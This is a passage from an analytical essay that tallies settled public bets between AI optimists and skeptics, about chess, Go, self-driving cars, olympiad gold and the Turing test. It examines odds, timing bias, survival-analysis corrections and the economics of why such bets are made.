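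Skeptics are one ahead if concessions don't count and one behind if they do. Their lead without concessions is weak, because Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2022 bet on its terms even if they had never conceded. A compiler who ignored the concession and applied those terms would make the first column 3–3.

In every column, skeptics won most of the bets made before 2020, and optimists won every decided bet made since. Dropping the Arlazarov bet for its missing paperwork, or merging Levy's three bets into one record, changes the size of the skeptics' early lead but doesn't remove it.

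Every main-list bet from before 2020 is about chess or Go, and none of the later ones is. The optimists may have done better in the later bets because AI reached a turning point around 2020 that skeptics missed, because the optimists themselves improved, or because the bets were no longer about games. Christiano's taxi bets are the only ones that could help separate date from subject, because he made them in 2016 and they weren't about a game. The skeptics won those too, which fits the explanation by date slightly better, but self-driving cars could simply be a hard problem.

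### Other people's lists

Nobody seems to have published an earlier tally of settled AI bets. The closest are scorecards of predictions and lists of one person's wagers, but their rules differ too much for their totals to be compared directly.

Caplan's inventory gives the wording, date and status of each of his bets, most of them on politics and economics. In one, he won $100 at even odds on US unemployment falling below 8% by mid-2015. The inventory lists that bet as "closed, Caplan won", the same status it gives to bets on which he had far less to gain.

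Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists only failed predictions, so it gives no failure rate. It counts 44 claims by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025, whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026. Each commitment gets its own row, so Elon Musk appears six times and Yudkowsky three times. The list is a web compilation of uncertain quality, and some of its rows overlap.

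Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* comes closer to a fair count because its questions were set before the answers were known. Scott Alexander took 32 milestones from a survey of AI experts and compared the year by which the experts gave each a 50% chance of happening with the year he judged that it happened. He concluded that the experts were "just right", neither too hopeful nor too cautious. But he called the grading "hard and subjective", and he had no opponent to dispute his dates, as Edwin Chen's staff had disputed his judgment of the llama images.

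### What the odds change

A bettor who risks $4 to win $1 on each of four bets, and wins three, gains $3 and loses $4. Counting only wins makes the bettor look successful, with a 75% success rate, but the bettor has lost $1 overall. At those odds, a bettor has to win 80% of the time to break even.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes an open bet at longer odds between Marcus and Brundage. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks at the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The tally will count one win for whichever side is right. If Brundage loses, that would understate how badly his confidence had failed, and if he wins, it would give the optimists a full win for a result he was supposed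 to be nearly sure of.

Most of the settled bets are simpler because the two sides risked equal amounts. The table lists what the skeptic won or lost on each main-list bet and the chance of success at which the optimist would have broken even.

| Bet | Skeptic's result | Optimist's break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1968 | +£1,250, less one unpaid share | 50% |
| Levy, 1974 | +$100 | 50% |
| Levy, 1977 | Lost a case of Scotch | About 50% |
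| Tromp, 1997 | +$1,000 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, to 2026 | −$500 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, to 2030 | −$500 | 75% |
| Vitor, 2022 | −$100 | 50% |
| Litt, 2025 | −$750 | 25% |

In dollars, skeptics won $1,100 and lost $1,850, a net loss of $750. Adding Levy's winnings in pounds, worth well over $2,000 at the time, puts them ahead. Total winnings mostly reflect who was willing to stake a lot, since the skeptics' lead depends on one bet between chess enthusiasts in 1968, and adjusting for inflation makes that bet even larger relative to the rest.

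A better adjustment gives each bet equal weight and compares the optimists' wins with the number the odds implied. If the odds had been fair, the optimists' expected number of wins would be the sum of their break-even probabilities. For the four bets on games, that sum is two, and they won one. For the three bets made since 2020, it is between 1.25 and 1.5, depending on whether we use the 2026 or the 2030 version of the 2022 offer, and they won all three. Overall, the optimists won four bets when the odds implied about 3.25 to 3.5. The adjustment doesn't change the direction of either result, but it makes Besiroglu's win over Litt count more than any other and Helm-Burger's count less.

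The optimists in the three recent bets risked $2,350 and won $1,850, a return of 79%. Helm-Burger's return is the least impressive. A reader of the offer by Barnett and Besiroglu complained that it asked people to tie up money for eight years for "a measly 33% return" (just under 4% a year), which an index fund would probably beat. But the bettors don't seem to have put money aside, and the concessions brought the payment forward to 2023, so Helm-Burger did much better than the terms implied.

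Paying one side's stake early can also make an even bet uneven. Readers of Caplan's blog Bet On It asked whether his exam bet with Barnett was at equal odds, since Barnett paid his $500 six years ahead. If a win would bring Barnett $1,000 in 2029, and he could have earned 50% on his $500 by then, he gives up $750 for a chance at $1,000 and needs a 75% chance of winning to break even.

Barnett avoided this problem in a later bet, described in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*. He will win $4,000 from Ted Sanders if world output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043, and lose $1,000 otherwise. Both amounts will be adjusted for the change in value of a US stock index fund since July 2023, so neither man loses by waiting. The stakes imply a break-even probability of 20%, as in the US growth bet, although Barnett's winnings would probably be worth more than usual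 if output had just jumped by 30%.

### How far an onlooker should move

The credit rule that Christiano applied to his exchange with Yudkowsky works for any two stated forecasts. If A gave an event probability a and B gave it b, an onlooker should multiply their trust in A relative to B by a/b if the event happens, and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. Yudkowsky gave the gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the rule doubles trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Without a gold, it would have raised trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.1.

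The lopsidedness is fair because neither man would have been surprised if AI had not won gold. Christiano would have needed between seven and eight contests without an AI gold to make up for what he lost from one gold. If they had made the same forecasts about eight or nine similar contests and AI had won gold in exactly one, they would have finished about level. AI would then have won gold about 12% of the time, roughly midway between their forecasts.

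A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* translated this into money. Each man gets 1,000 units of play money and stakes whatever maximises the long-run growth of his bankroll given his own forecast (the Kelly rule). The reader picked odds of nine to one, but two such bettors would actually trade at 12%, the average of their forecasts. At that price, Christiano risks 333 units to win 45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, which is the factor of two. Otherwise they end up with 955 and 1,045, which is the factor of 1.1. Christiano's position resembles that of the bettor who risks $4 to win $1, so how often it pays off is a poor way to judge it.

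The factor depends on which of a person's forecasts is used. On the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled saying "<4%" early in the conversation. With that figure, the gold would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of more than four. Christiano also wrote in the 2022 post that he would have considered it a smaller win for Yudkowsky if their forecasts had been one-third for Christiano and two-thirds for Yudkowsky. The formula gives Yudkowsky the same factor of two if the event happens, but with those forecasts it also gives Christiano a factor of two if it doesn't.

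Other readers put numbers on their own beliefs. One gave 30%, which would get 3.75 times Christiano's credit and nearly twice Yudkowsky's, but could offer only an intuition when asked for the reasoning. That is a good reason not to apply the factors mechanically. The reader who thought a doubling was far too strong suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold, and Christiano's by 1.005 without one, and added that a gold in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025. Christiano explained that the update should be smaller because people already have other evidence about both men, and because a few hours' thought about an exam is a poor sample of either man's whole view of AI.

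The odds of a money bet only set limits on the probabilities each side had in mind. Litt broke even if the chance of Besiroglu's event was 25%, so presumably he thought it lower and Besiroglu thought it higher, but their estimates could have differed by a factor of 1.2 or 10. The limits are tighter for the 2030 bet. Barnett said when he took it that he had more than a 50% chance of losing, and Helm-Burger needed at least a 75% chance of winning to break even. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the optimists' success favours Helm-Burger over Barnett by less than a factor of two. Of the eight counted results, this one should probably change an onlooker's view least, even though Barnett paid up and wrote a long apology for his reasoning.

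### How close the results were

The tally counts a win by eleven years the same as a win by one. Comparing the time each bet allowed with the time the capability took to arrive shows how far off the losing side was. Where the arrival date is uncertain, the table gives a range.

| Bet | Time allowed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats Levy | 10 years | 16 to 21 years |
| A program beats Tromp | 13 years | 13 to 14 years |
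| Driverless taxis in ten cities | 7½ years | About 10½ years |
| An AI wins olympiad gold | 3½ years | 3½ years |
| Two of seven milestones by 2026 | 3¾ years | At most 3¼ years |
| Three of five scenes drawn correctly | 3 years | 2¼ to 3 years |

McCarthy's prediction was off by as much as the full length of his bet. The other losers were much closer, and Cook may have been right about the programs and wrong only about which one he could get to the match. The optimists' widest margin was on the 2030 version of the Barnett and Besiroglu offer, whose terms were met more than four years early. Litt's bet may turn out to have a similar margin, but the papers he expects had not appeared when he conceded.

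Some of these dates are uncertain. The lower figure for the five scenes comes from a claim, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that one of Google's image generators had passed by September 2024, but the person who made the claim hadn't posted the pictures and couldn't remember all the details. The olympiad date is the date of the exam, and the models may have been good enough some weeks earlier. Skeptics' long margins are partly a result of how margins are measured, since an optimist can't win by more than the length of the bet, while a skeptic's margin can keep growing for decades.

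Counting money bets, concessions and the public forecast, the score is 3–5, but moving the deadlines by a year would change it. If every deadline except those of the two one-year endgame bets had been a year earlier, Vitor would probably have beaten Alexander and Christiano would have won the olympiad exchange on the 2024 result, making the score 5–3. If those deadlines had been a year later, Cook would probably have beaten Tromp by entering Zen, making it 2–6.

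## Why optimists' wins are recorded first

In a bet that AI will do something by a certain date, the optimist can win on any day before the deadline, but the skeptic can win only when the deadline arrives. Levy, a skeptic, began his deciding match against Chess 4.7 five days before his ten-year bet ended, and Tromp, another skeptic, played his match in the last four days of a thirteen-year bet. Besiroglu, an optimist, won three and a half years early. A count made while many bets are still running will therefore include a larger share of the optimists' eventual wins than of the skeptics'.

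### A hundred bets with five-year deadlines

Suppose people make 100 bets on the same day, each with a five-year deadline. The predicted event happens in half of them, at times spread evenly over the five years, so the optimists win ten bets a year.

| End of year | Optimists' wins | Skeptics' wins | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
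| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose optimists and skeptics are equally good at betting, and each side will eventually win 50 of 100 bets. After two years, optimists have won all 20 of the bets that have settled. Skeptics will win 50 of the 80 that are still open, but nobody can know that yet.

Real bets start in different years, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If people made 100 new bets like these at the start of every year, the optimists would lead 150–50 after five years, because four of the five batches would still be running. After ten years they would lead 400–300. The lead would be larger if the number of new bets grew each year, as seems to have happened with bets on AI.

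Whoever bets that an event will happen has the advantage, even if that person is gloomy about AI. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet on a crash before the end of 2026, so he could have won early. Abramovitch had to wait until the time ran out or the revenue figures made a crash impossible under the terms. Bets on a fixed measurement period avoid this problem. Manheim and Grilo's bet depends on average unemployment over 2027, so both have to wait for the same figures.

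### Concessions and early claims

Concessions put optimists even further ahead in the early record. Suppose each losing skeptic in the example concedes a year before the event. Optimists then lead 30–0 after two years and 50–0 after four, a year before any skeptic can win. Optimists can concede early too, but they have less reason to, because a breakthrough may still come before the deadline. No optimist on the main list conceded long before a deadline.

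A skeptic who concedes is giving a new forecast, and the event may not have happened yet. Litt conceded while saying that the models had not yet met the terms. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster similarly abandons a prediction that at the end of 2026 AI agents would still fail about half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. With ten months of further progress to come, the forecaster decided that the prediction was no longer very plausible. The reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion is still an estimate of what agents will do in December.

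If skeptics concede whenever they think they have a 10% chance of winning, and they judge this accurately, they would have won about one in ten of the bets they concede. A tally that includes concessions counts all of these bets as wins for the optimists. Barnett's concession proved correct, since AI met two of the seven conditions before the earlier deadline, but we don't yet know whether Litt's will.

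Optimists can also claim victory too soon. If Vitor had paid when Scott Alexander first claimed to have won the image bet, the tally would show a win in September 2022. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that the better of the two models the graders tested in January 2024 was still one scene short. Each new model gives an optimist another chance to persuade a judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of premature claims, an optimist who makes five of them has a 23% chance of an unearned win. Skeptics can rarely claim a win early, because they would have to show before the deadline that AI will fail to do something in time.

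### Counting only bets whose time is up

The simplest correction is to leave out every bet until its deadline passes, even if it is settled earlier. In the example of 100 bets, someone who follows this rule has nothing to report for five years and then reports the correct score of 50–50.

Under this rule, the tally excludes Litt's bet and the version of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer that runs to 2030. The offer's other version still counts as a win for the optimists. The wager between Vassar and azsantosk is also excluded for now, because its deadline is in 2026. Each cell lists skeptics' wins first.

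| | As recorded, with concessions | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | 3–4 | 3–3 |
| Plus the public forecast | 3–5 | 3–4 |
| Plus uncounted bets | 4–7 | 4–5 |
| Main list, made before 2020 | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| Main list, made in 2020 or later | 0–3 | 0–2 |

Skeptics and optimists are tied on the main list after the correction, and optimists still have every win since 2020. But only two main-list bets made since then have reached their deadlines, so skeptics have had just two chances to win one. Lee may still beat Avent over self-driving cars this year. After that, skeptics can't win another of the documented bets until the end of 2027.

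This rule is also biased. Of the bets made since 2020, it includes only those with short deadlines, and an optimist who agrees to a deadline of three or four years probably expects faster progress than one who asks for ten. The long bets, on driverless cars and economic growth, will not count for years.

However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, shows more misses than hits. In September 2026, it listed one hit, the olympiad gold, and four misses, including the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All five deadlines had passed by then, so the timing effect doesn't explain this result, but it could affect later ones. The site won't score six other forecasts until they are settled, and it marks three of those as on track. If one of the six comes true early, it will count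 as a hit at once, but a miss won't count until the deadline passes.

### Counting the years of waiting

The other correction keeps the open bets and uses what they have already shown. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know how long each has survived so far. Survival analysis is the set of methods for using this incomplete information.

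In the simplest version, a researcher divides the number of deaths by the total years of patient follow-up. For bets, the arrival of the capability takes the place of death. After two years of the 100-bet example, 80 bets have run for two years without the capability arriving, for a total of 160 years. The other 20 ran for an average of one year, adding 20 years. Twenty arrivals in 180 years is a rate r of about 11% a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the capability arrives within T years is 1 − e^(−rT), or about 43% for five years.

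The true figure in the example is 50%. The estimate is too low because the rate rises over time, as the same number of events occurs each year among fewer and fewer open bets. It is still far closer to the true figure than the 100% a reader might infer from a score of 20–0.

We can do the same calculation for the money bets made since 2020. The table names the optimist first and gives the waiting time until the event, the concession or early October 2026.

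| Bet | Years of waiting | Were the terms met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. and Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | 3.3 | Yes |
| Alexander v. Vitor | 3.0 | Yes |
| azsantosk v. Vassar | 2.2 | Apparently |
| Carmack v. Atwood | 4.6 | No |
| Barnett v. Caplan, exams | 3.7 | Nobody has run the test |
| Barnett v. Sanders, growth | 3.2 | No |
| Brundage v. Marcus | 1.8 | No ruling |
| Besiroglu v. Litt | 1.4 | Not when Litt conceded |
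| MacAskill and others v. Moll and Ho, growth | 0.2 | No |

Three events in 23.4 years of waiting make a rate of about 13% a year, or a 47% chance within five years. A compiler who counted concessions and the unconfirmed Vassar bet would score the same nine bets 4–0 to the optimists. (Manheim's bet is missing because nothing could decide it before 2027. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky would lower the rate only slightly.)

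The 47% is not a forecast for any particular bet, because a single rate is crude for bets as different as drawing a fox in lipstick and 30% growth in world output. Two of the three events also depended on the same olympiad medals. If Caplan graded the six exams tomorrow and an AI passed, the estimate would rise to roughly 60%. Adding one bet that has been open since 2002 would cut it to 27%.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

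That bet, between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, was to be the first on the Long Now Foundation's register. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the total stake as $20,000.

Turing left out many practical details of his test, such as how long the conversation should last. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fills them in. Each bettor appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, a total of 24 hours per trial. The candidates may invent life stories.

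To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking requirement is stricter than it sounds. If judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places. It has to finish in the top two, so it would meet the requirement in a single trial only about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favour.

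Kurzweil can have several attempts, however. He may call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money, though the foundation need not hold more than two before the final one. If the ranking were the only obstacle, and the computer had an independent 50% chance in each of three sessions, it would have a seven in eight chance of passing at least once. Each session includes at least three trials, but Kurzweil does not specify how many the computer has to pass. The committee would have to decide, and its choice could affect the result as much as any improvement in the models.

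There is no public record of a session, and neither man has conceded. The best evidence about how a computer would do comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then judged which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. The rate was 56% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions and 23% for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, according to *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026).

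The experiment was much easier than the bet, though a casual reader would think Rao's headline settled the matter. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes chats of five or fifteen minutes. A judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate, long enough to check whether it remembers what it said an hour ago or can learn something new. Kurzweil himself has been cautious. In 2014, when people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he posted a transcript to show its weaknesses and said he expected many more dubious claims.

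In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Two months earlier, traders on Manifold had given him 60%. Part of the gap may come from Manifold's rule that the Long Now Foundation must announce Kurzweil as the winner, which requires someone to organise the test. Both figures predate the past year's models.

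### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage will have a result sooner. Brundage needs AI to be capable of eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage sort the tasks by the level of person who could do them:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn the basics of almost any new video game.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who may not be a programmer.
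- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, make Nobel-level discoveries, and turn published proofs into a form a computer can check.

They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but removed anything that needed a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task was technically feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had done it. Ten separate specialised systems would not count. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that build on existing computer-readable libraries and set a pass mark of 20 out of 20 papers.

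Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and three of them require books, screenplays and discoveries of prize-winning quality. AI must therefore do at least one of those three even if it does all the others. Suppose each of the other seven tasks has a 95% chance, each of the three prize-level tasks has a 50% chance, and all are independent. Brundage would then win about 74% of the time, short of the 91% he needs to break even at his odds. A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since few people could do any of the three. In January 2025, 54 users of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

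The odds are less harsh than they look, because each man has promised to donate his full stake whoever wins, and the result only determines who chooses the charities.

Neither man has publicly conceded, and there is no ruling. Of the four hardest tasks, the proof task looks closest to being met, since Harmonic's system has already turned new proofs into a checkable form. A panel might also accept one of this year's mathematical results as a Nobel-level discovery, though the terms require a "paradigm-shifting" one made with little or no human help, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

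The evidence on creative work is indirect. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 review of predictions, considered whether AI could turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure with ten hours of play that matched an admired example of the genre. The reviewer consulted two AI models, and both rated the goal as clearly unmet. How well AI can learn video games is also uncertain. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game through repeated play. That test may be harder than learning the basics of a video game, and companies have released stronger models since.

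Marcus and Brundage gave the panel as long as it needs, perhaps months, so the result may not come until 2028.

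## Which bets get made and which get reported

Waiting for every deadline would correct the timing problem, but the tally would still leave out bets that people never made or never reported. Arguments about AI are common, but few lead to settled bets. A disagreement enters the tally only if the two people find each other, disagree enough to make a bet worthwhile, agree on terms and odds, and publish the result.

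Not every proposed bet leads to a public result. Comma.ai and Elon Musk could not agree on terms. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer thought he had a bet, but he and Barnett had never finalised it. Besiroglu and Mike Knoop made a bet but have not disclosed its terms or result.

These losses would do little harm if they were random. Suppose 1,000 pairs of people disagree about AI and the optimist is right in half the cases. If 1% of the disagreements reach the public record regardless of who is right, the tally is 5–5. If 1.6% of the optimists' wins are recorded and only 0.4% of the skeptics', the tally is 8–2, which looks like strong evidence that optimists have better judgment.

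### Why two rational people might never bet

Economists have a theoretical reason to expect few bets between sensible people. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. Each then sees different evidence and revises the probability of some event. Aumann proved that if the revised probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

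The proof is short. Suppose that in every situation their common knowledge leaves open, one person's probability for the event is 70% and the other's is 40%. The event's probability across all those situations together would then have to be both 70% and 40%, which is impossible with a shared prior.

Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. If both began by thinking every bias equally likely, the one who saw heads now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the other puts it at one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

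If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, they may not agree after one exchange. Three heads in four tosses also gives two-thirds, so a person who hears that figure can't tell how much evidence it is based on and may trust their own tosses more. Aumann's result implies that if they keep exchanging revised figures, they will eventually agree.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the argument to trades, including bets. They assumed that people dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have made every worthwhile trade before any private information arrives. They also assumed that when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Under these conditions, private information alone never gives people a reason to trade.

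In an example from their paper, Ann and Ben are considering a $1 bet at even odds on a yes-or-no question, with Ann betting on yes. The evidence can be in any of five states, and neither can always tell which.

| State of the evidence | How likely | Chance of yes | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
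| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the state is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes "yes" two-thirds likely. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes "no" two-thirds likely. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept the bet and expect to profit.

Ann and Ben lose their reason to bet if each asks why the other is willing. In state 1, Ben knows that yes is 80% likely and refuses. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the state must be 2, where yes is only 25% likely, and Ann should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". Both would therefore accept only in state 3, where the chance of yes is exactly one-half. Both can work this out, so neither can expect a profit, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

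Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) reached a similar conclusion about negotiation in *Don't Bet on It*. If two people share a prior and each knows what kind of evidence the other might have, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

When Christiano bet on driverless taxis, about a dozen people took the other side. He could have treated their willingness to bet as a warning, but he kept betting and lost.

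### Why people bet anyway

Real bettors don't meet the assumptions. Milgrom and Stokey allow people to start with different views of the event itself, but only if they have already traded on those differences. Most people who argue about AI have never bet on it with each other, so if they start from different views, both can reasonably expect to gain from a first bet. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that the two people's shared prior and the way each revises it are common knowledge between them.

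Whether reasonable people can have different priors is disputed. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. But he did not consider the evidence conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

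Cowen and Hanson (2004) give a less flattering explanation in *Are Disagreements Honest?* They argue that Aumann's result holds under much weaker assumptions, and that people disagree largely because each believes they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Two people who both overrate their judgment this way can each be eager to bet.

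Some bettors hardly care about the expected profit. The programmer who wrote the original software for Long Bets commented under Jeff Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that nobody makes a long bet to raise more money for charity. He thinks bettors want a clear public test of two opposing opinions. Others enjoy the contest. The prize was presumably not the main attraction when Levy bet a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's vodka.

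### Why bettors hold more extreme views

People who start with different probabilities may still not bet if those probabilities are too close. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) analyses two such people, who each then receive a private signal, a number that tends to be higher if the event will happen. An outsider sets the odds, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. In the paper's example, they never bet unless their initial odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) differ by more than a factor of four. Someone who starts at 50% could bet with someone below 20%, but not with someone at 25%.

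Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% on the olympiad gold correspond to odds of about 0.09 and 0.19, which differ by a factor of 2.2. That is less than the factor of four in Morris's example, where no price would have persuaded both of them to bet. The factor of four depends on how informative the signals are, so it doesn't apply directly to real bettors, but they have the same reason to be cautious.

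A large gap still doesn't guarantee a bet. Morris also considers two people who start at 75% and 25%, a ninefold difference in odds. At even odds, the first accepts only if their signal is in the upper half of the range, and the second only if theirs is in the lower half. Both accept only three times in sixteen.

This kind of caution removes moderates from the record. Suppose nine people put the chance of an AI milestone at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and any two of them will bet only if their odds differ by more than a factor of four. Of the 36 possible pairs, 17 can bet. The people at 10% and 90% each have six possible opponents, and the person at 50% has two.

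A public offer selects even more strongly for confident bettors. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer went to a whole forum, and Nathan Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 version, needed at least a 75% chance of winning to break even. Readers who gave the milestones a 50% or 60% chance had no reason to take those odds. His win is therefore much stronger evidence for his own confident view than for the views of a typical reader who expected fast progress.

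The same applies to skeptics. Caplan bet on his exams partly because he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Someone who expected chatbots to improve quickly but to change the economy slowly would have had little reason to take Caplan's side at even odds, so his probable loss is almost no evidence about that person's judgment.

### An empty betting column

In 2018 AI Magazine started a column called The AI Bookie to collect bets from AI researchers. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on bets* (2021) that researchers universally approved of the idea but responded to requests for bets with "nearly universal silence". The column had published three full bets in about three years, on whether voice interfaces would become standard, on autonomous weapons, and on whether machine learning would stop needing humans to label data.

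The column's editors got all three bets by what they call "arm twisting". One of the editors was a bettor in the first. An editor of the magazine recruited people for the second at a symposium. For the third, the column's editors took over a conference workshop for an hour, divided the participants into groups and had them take sides. One group kept working on its bet for nearly a year. The column also published ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a prominent AI researcher, as bets awaiting challengers, but no one came forward.

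Welty and colleagues suggest several obstacles to betting. A bettor has roughly a 50% chance of being publicly wrong, which is unusual in science. Writing a bet takes months and earns less credit than a journal article. Researchers also learn to test hypotheses but not to look for points of real disagreement. The team found that writing the terms often changed the disagreement and eventually the bettors' positions, much as Geanakoplos and Sebenius would expect. Some disagreements may therefore disappear before anyone bets on them.

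AI researchers rarely bet, even when editors ask them to. The tally therefore includes few of the people who are probably best informed on both sides. Most of the recent bettors on the main list met through blogs, forums or social media, so the results mainly reflect the judgment of people who argue there.

### When a long bet is worth making

The Long Now Foundation's register has had similar trouble. When the writer Gwern, who later judged the image bet, reviewed the site in 2017 in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, it had collected 29 bets in fifteen years, and about 207 predictions still had no challenger. Of the roughly $1.04 million at stake, $1 million was in one bet between the investor Warren Buffett and Ted Seides of Protégé Partners on whether hedge funds could outperform a stock index.

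Gwern blames the scarcity of bets on poor maintenance and publicity, the requirement of even odds, and the cost of tying up money. The even-odds rule excludes many real disagreements. If a skeptic gives a milestone a 10% chance and an optimist gives it 40%, both could accept a bet at 3:1, but at even odds both would want to bet on "no".

To measure the cost of waiting, Gwern compared a bet with investing the same stake in a stock index for later donation. He assumed the index would return 7% a year and guessed the foundation's cautious fund would return 3%. On a bet lasting t years, a bettor with probability p of winning comes out ahead on average if 2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t. Kaufman instead assumed the foundation would also earn 7% but keep half of the growth. The table gives the probability of winning needed to break even under each set of assumptions.

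| Length of bet | Gwern's assumptions | Kaufman's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 5 years | 60% | 58% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | 77% |
| 27 years | Impossible | 86% |

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test was to run for about 27 years. On Gwern's assumptions, neither man could have raised more for charity by betting, even if he had been certain to win. Kaufman's figures are more favorable to betting, but he later acknowledged that the foundation invests more cautiously than he had assumed.

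On Gwern's figures, a ten-year bet makes financial sense for both sides only if the optimist gives the event at least a 73% chance and the skeptic gives it at most 27%. A high cost of waiting therefore has the same effect as Morris's private signals: only people who disagree strongly or don't mind the cost will bet. Informal bets without money in escrow, like most of the recent ones on the main list, largely avoid the problem.

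### Which side each effect favours

People tend to bet on questions that can be scored. The AI Bookie discouraged bets that were "too general to be evaluated". *Place Your Bets* (Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, 2020) turned the broad question about human labelling into a percentage of papers at AI conferences. Recent AI systems have done better on tasks that are easy to score than on messy physical work, as the split result of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions shows. Betting mainly on scorable questions therefore favours optimists if people treat the tally as a verdict on AI in general, though the optimists were right on the narrow questions they bet on. The effect also changes over time, since Go was easy to score in 2010 and the skeptic won.

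A bet's deadline affects which skeptics will accept it. Suppose one skeptic thinks a capability has an even chance of arriving within 12 years, and another thinks it will never arrive. An optimist who offers an even-odds bet with a 15-year deadline will find a taker only in the second. Cautious skeptics therefore avoid many losing bets, and the recorded losses make skeptics in general look worse than they are. Vitor's bet may be an example. He thought Alexander's problem was "AI-complete", while the Metaculus forecasters who gave Alexander a 90% chance of winning by the end of 2023 had no reason to take Vitor's side at even odds.

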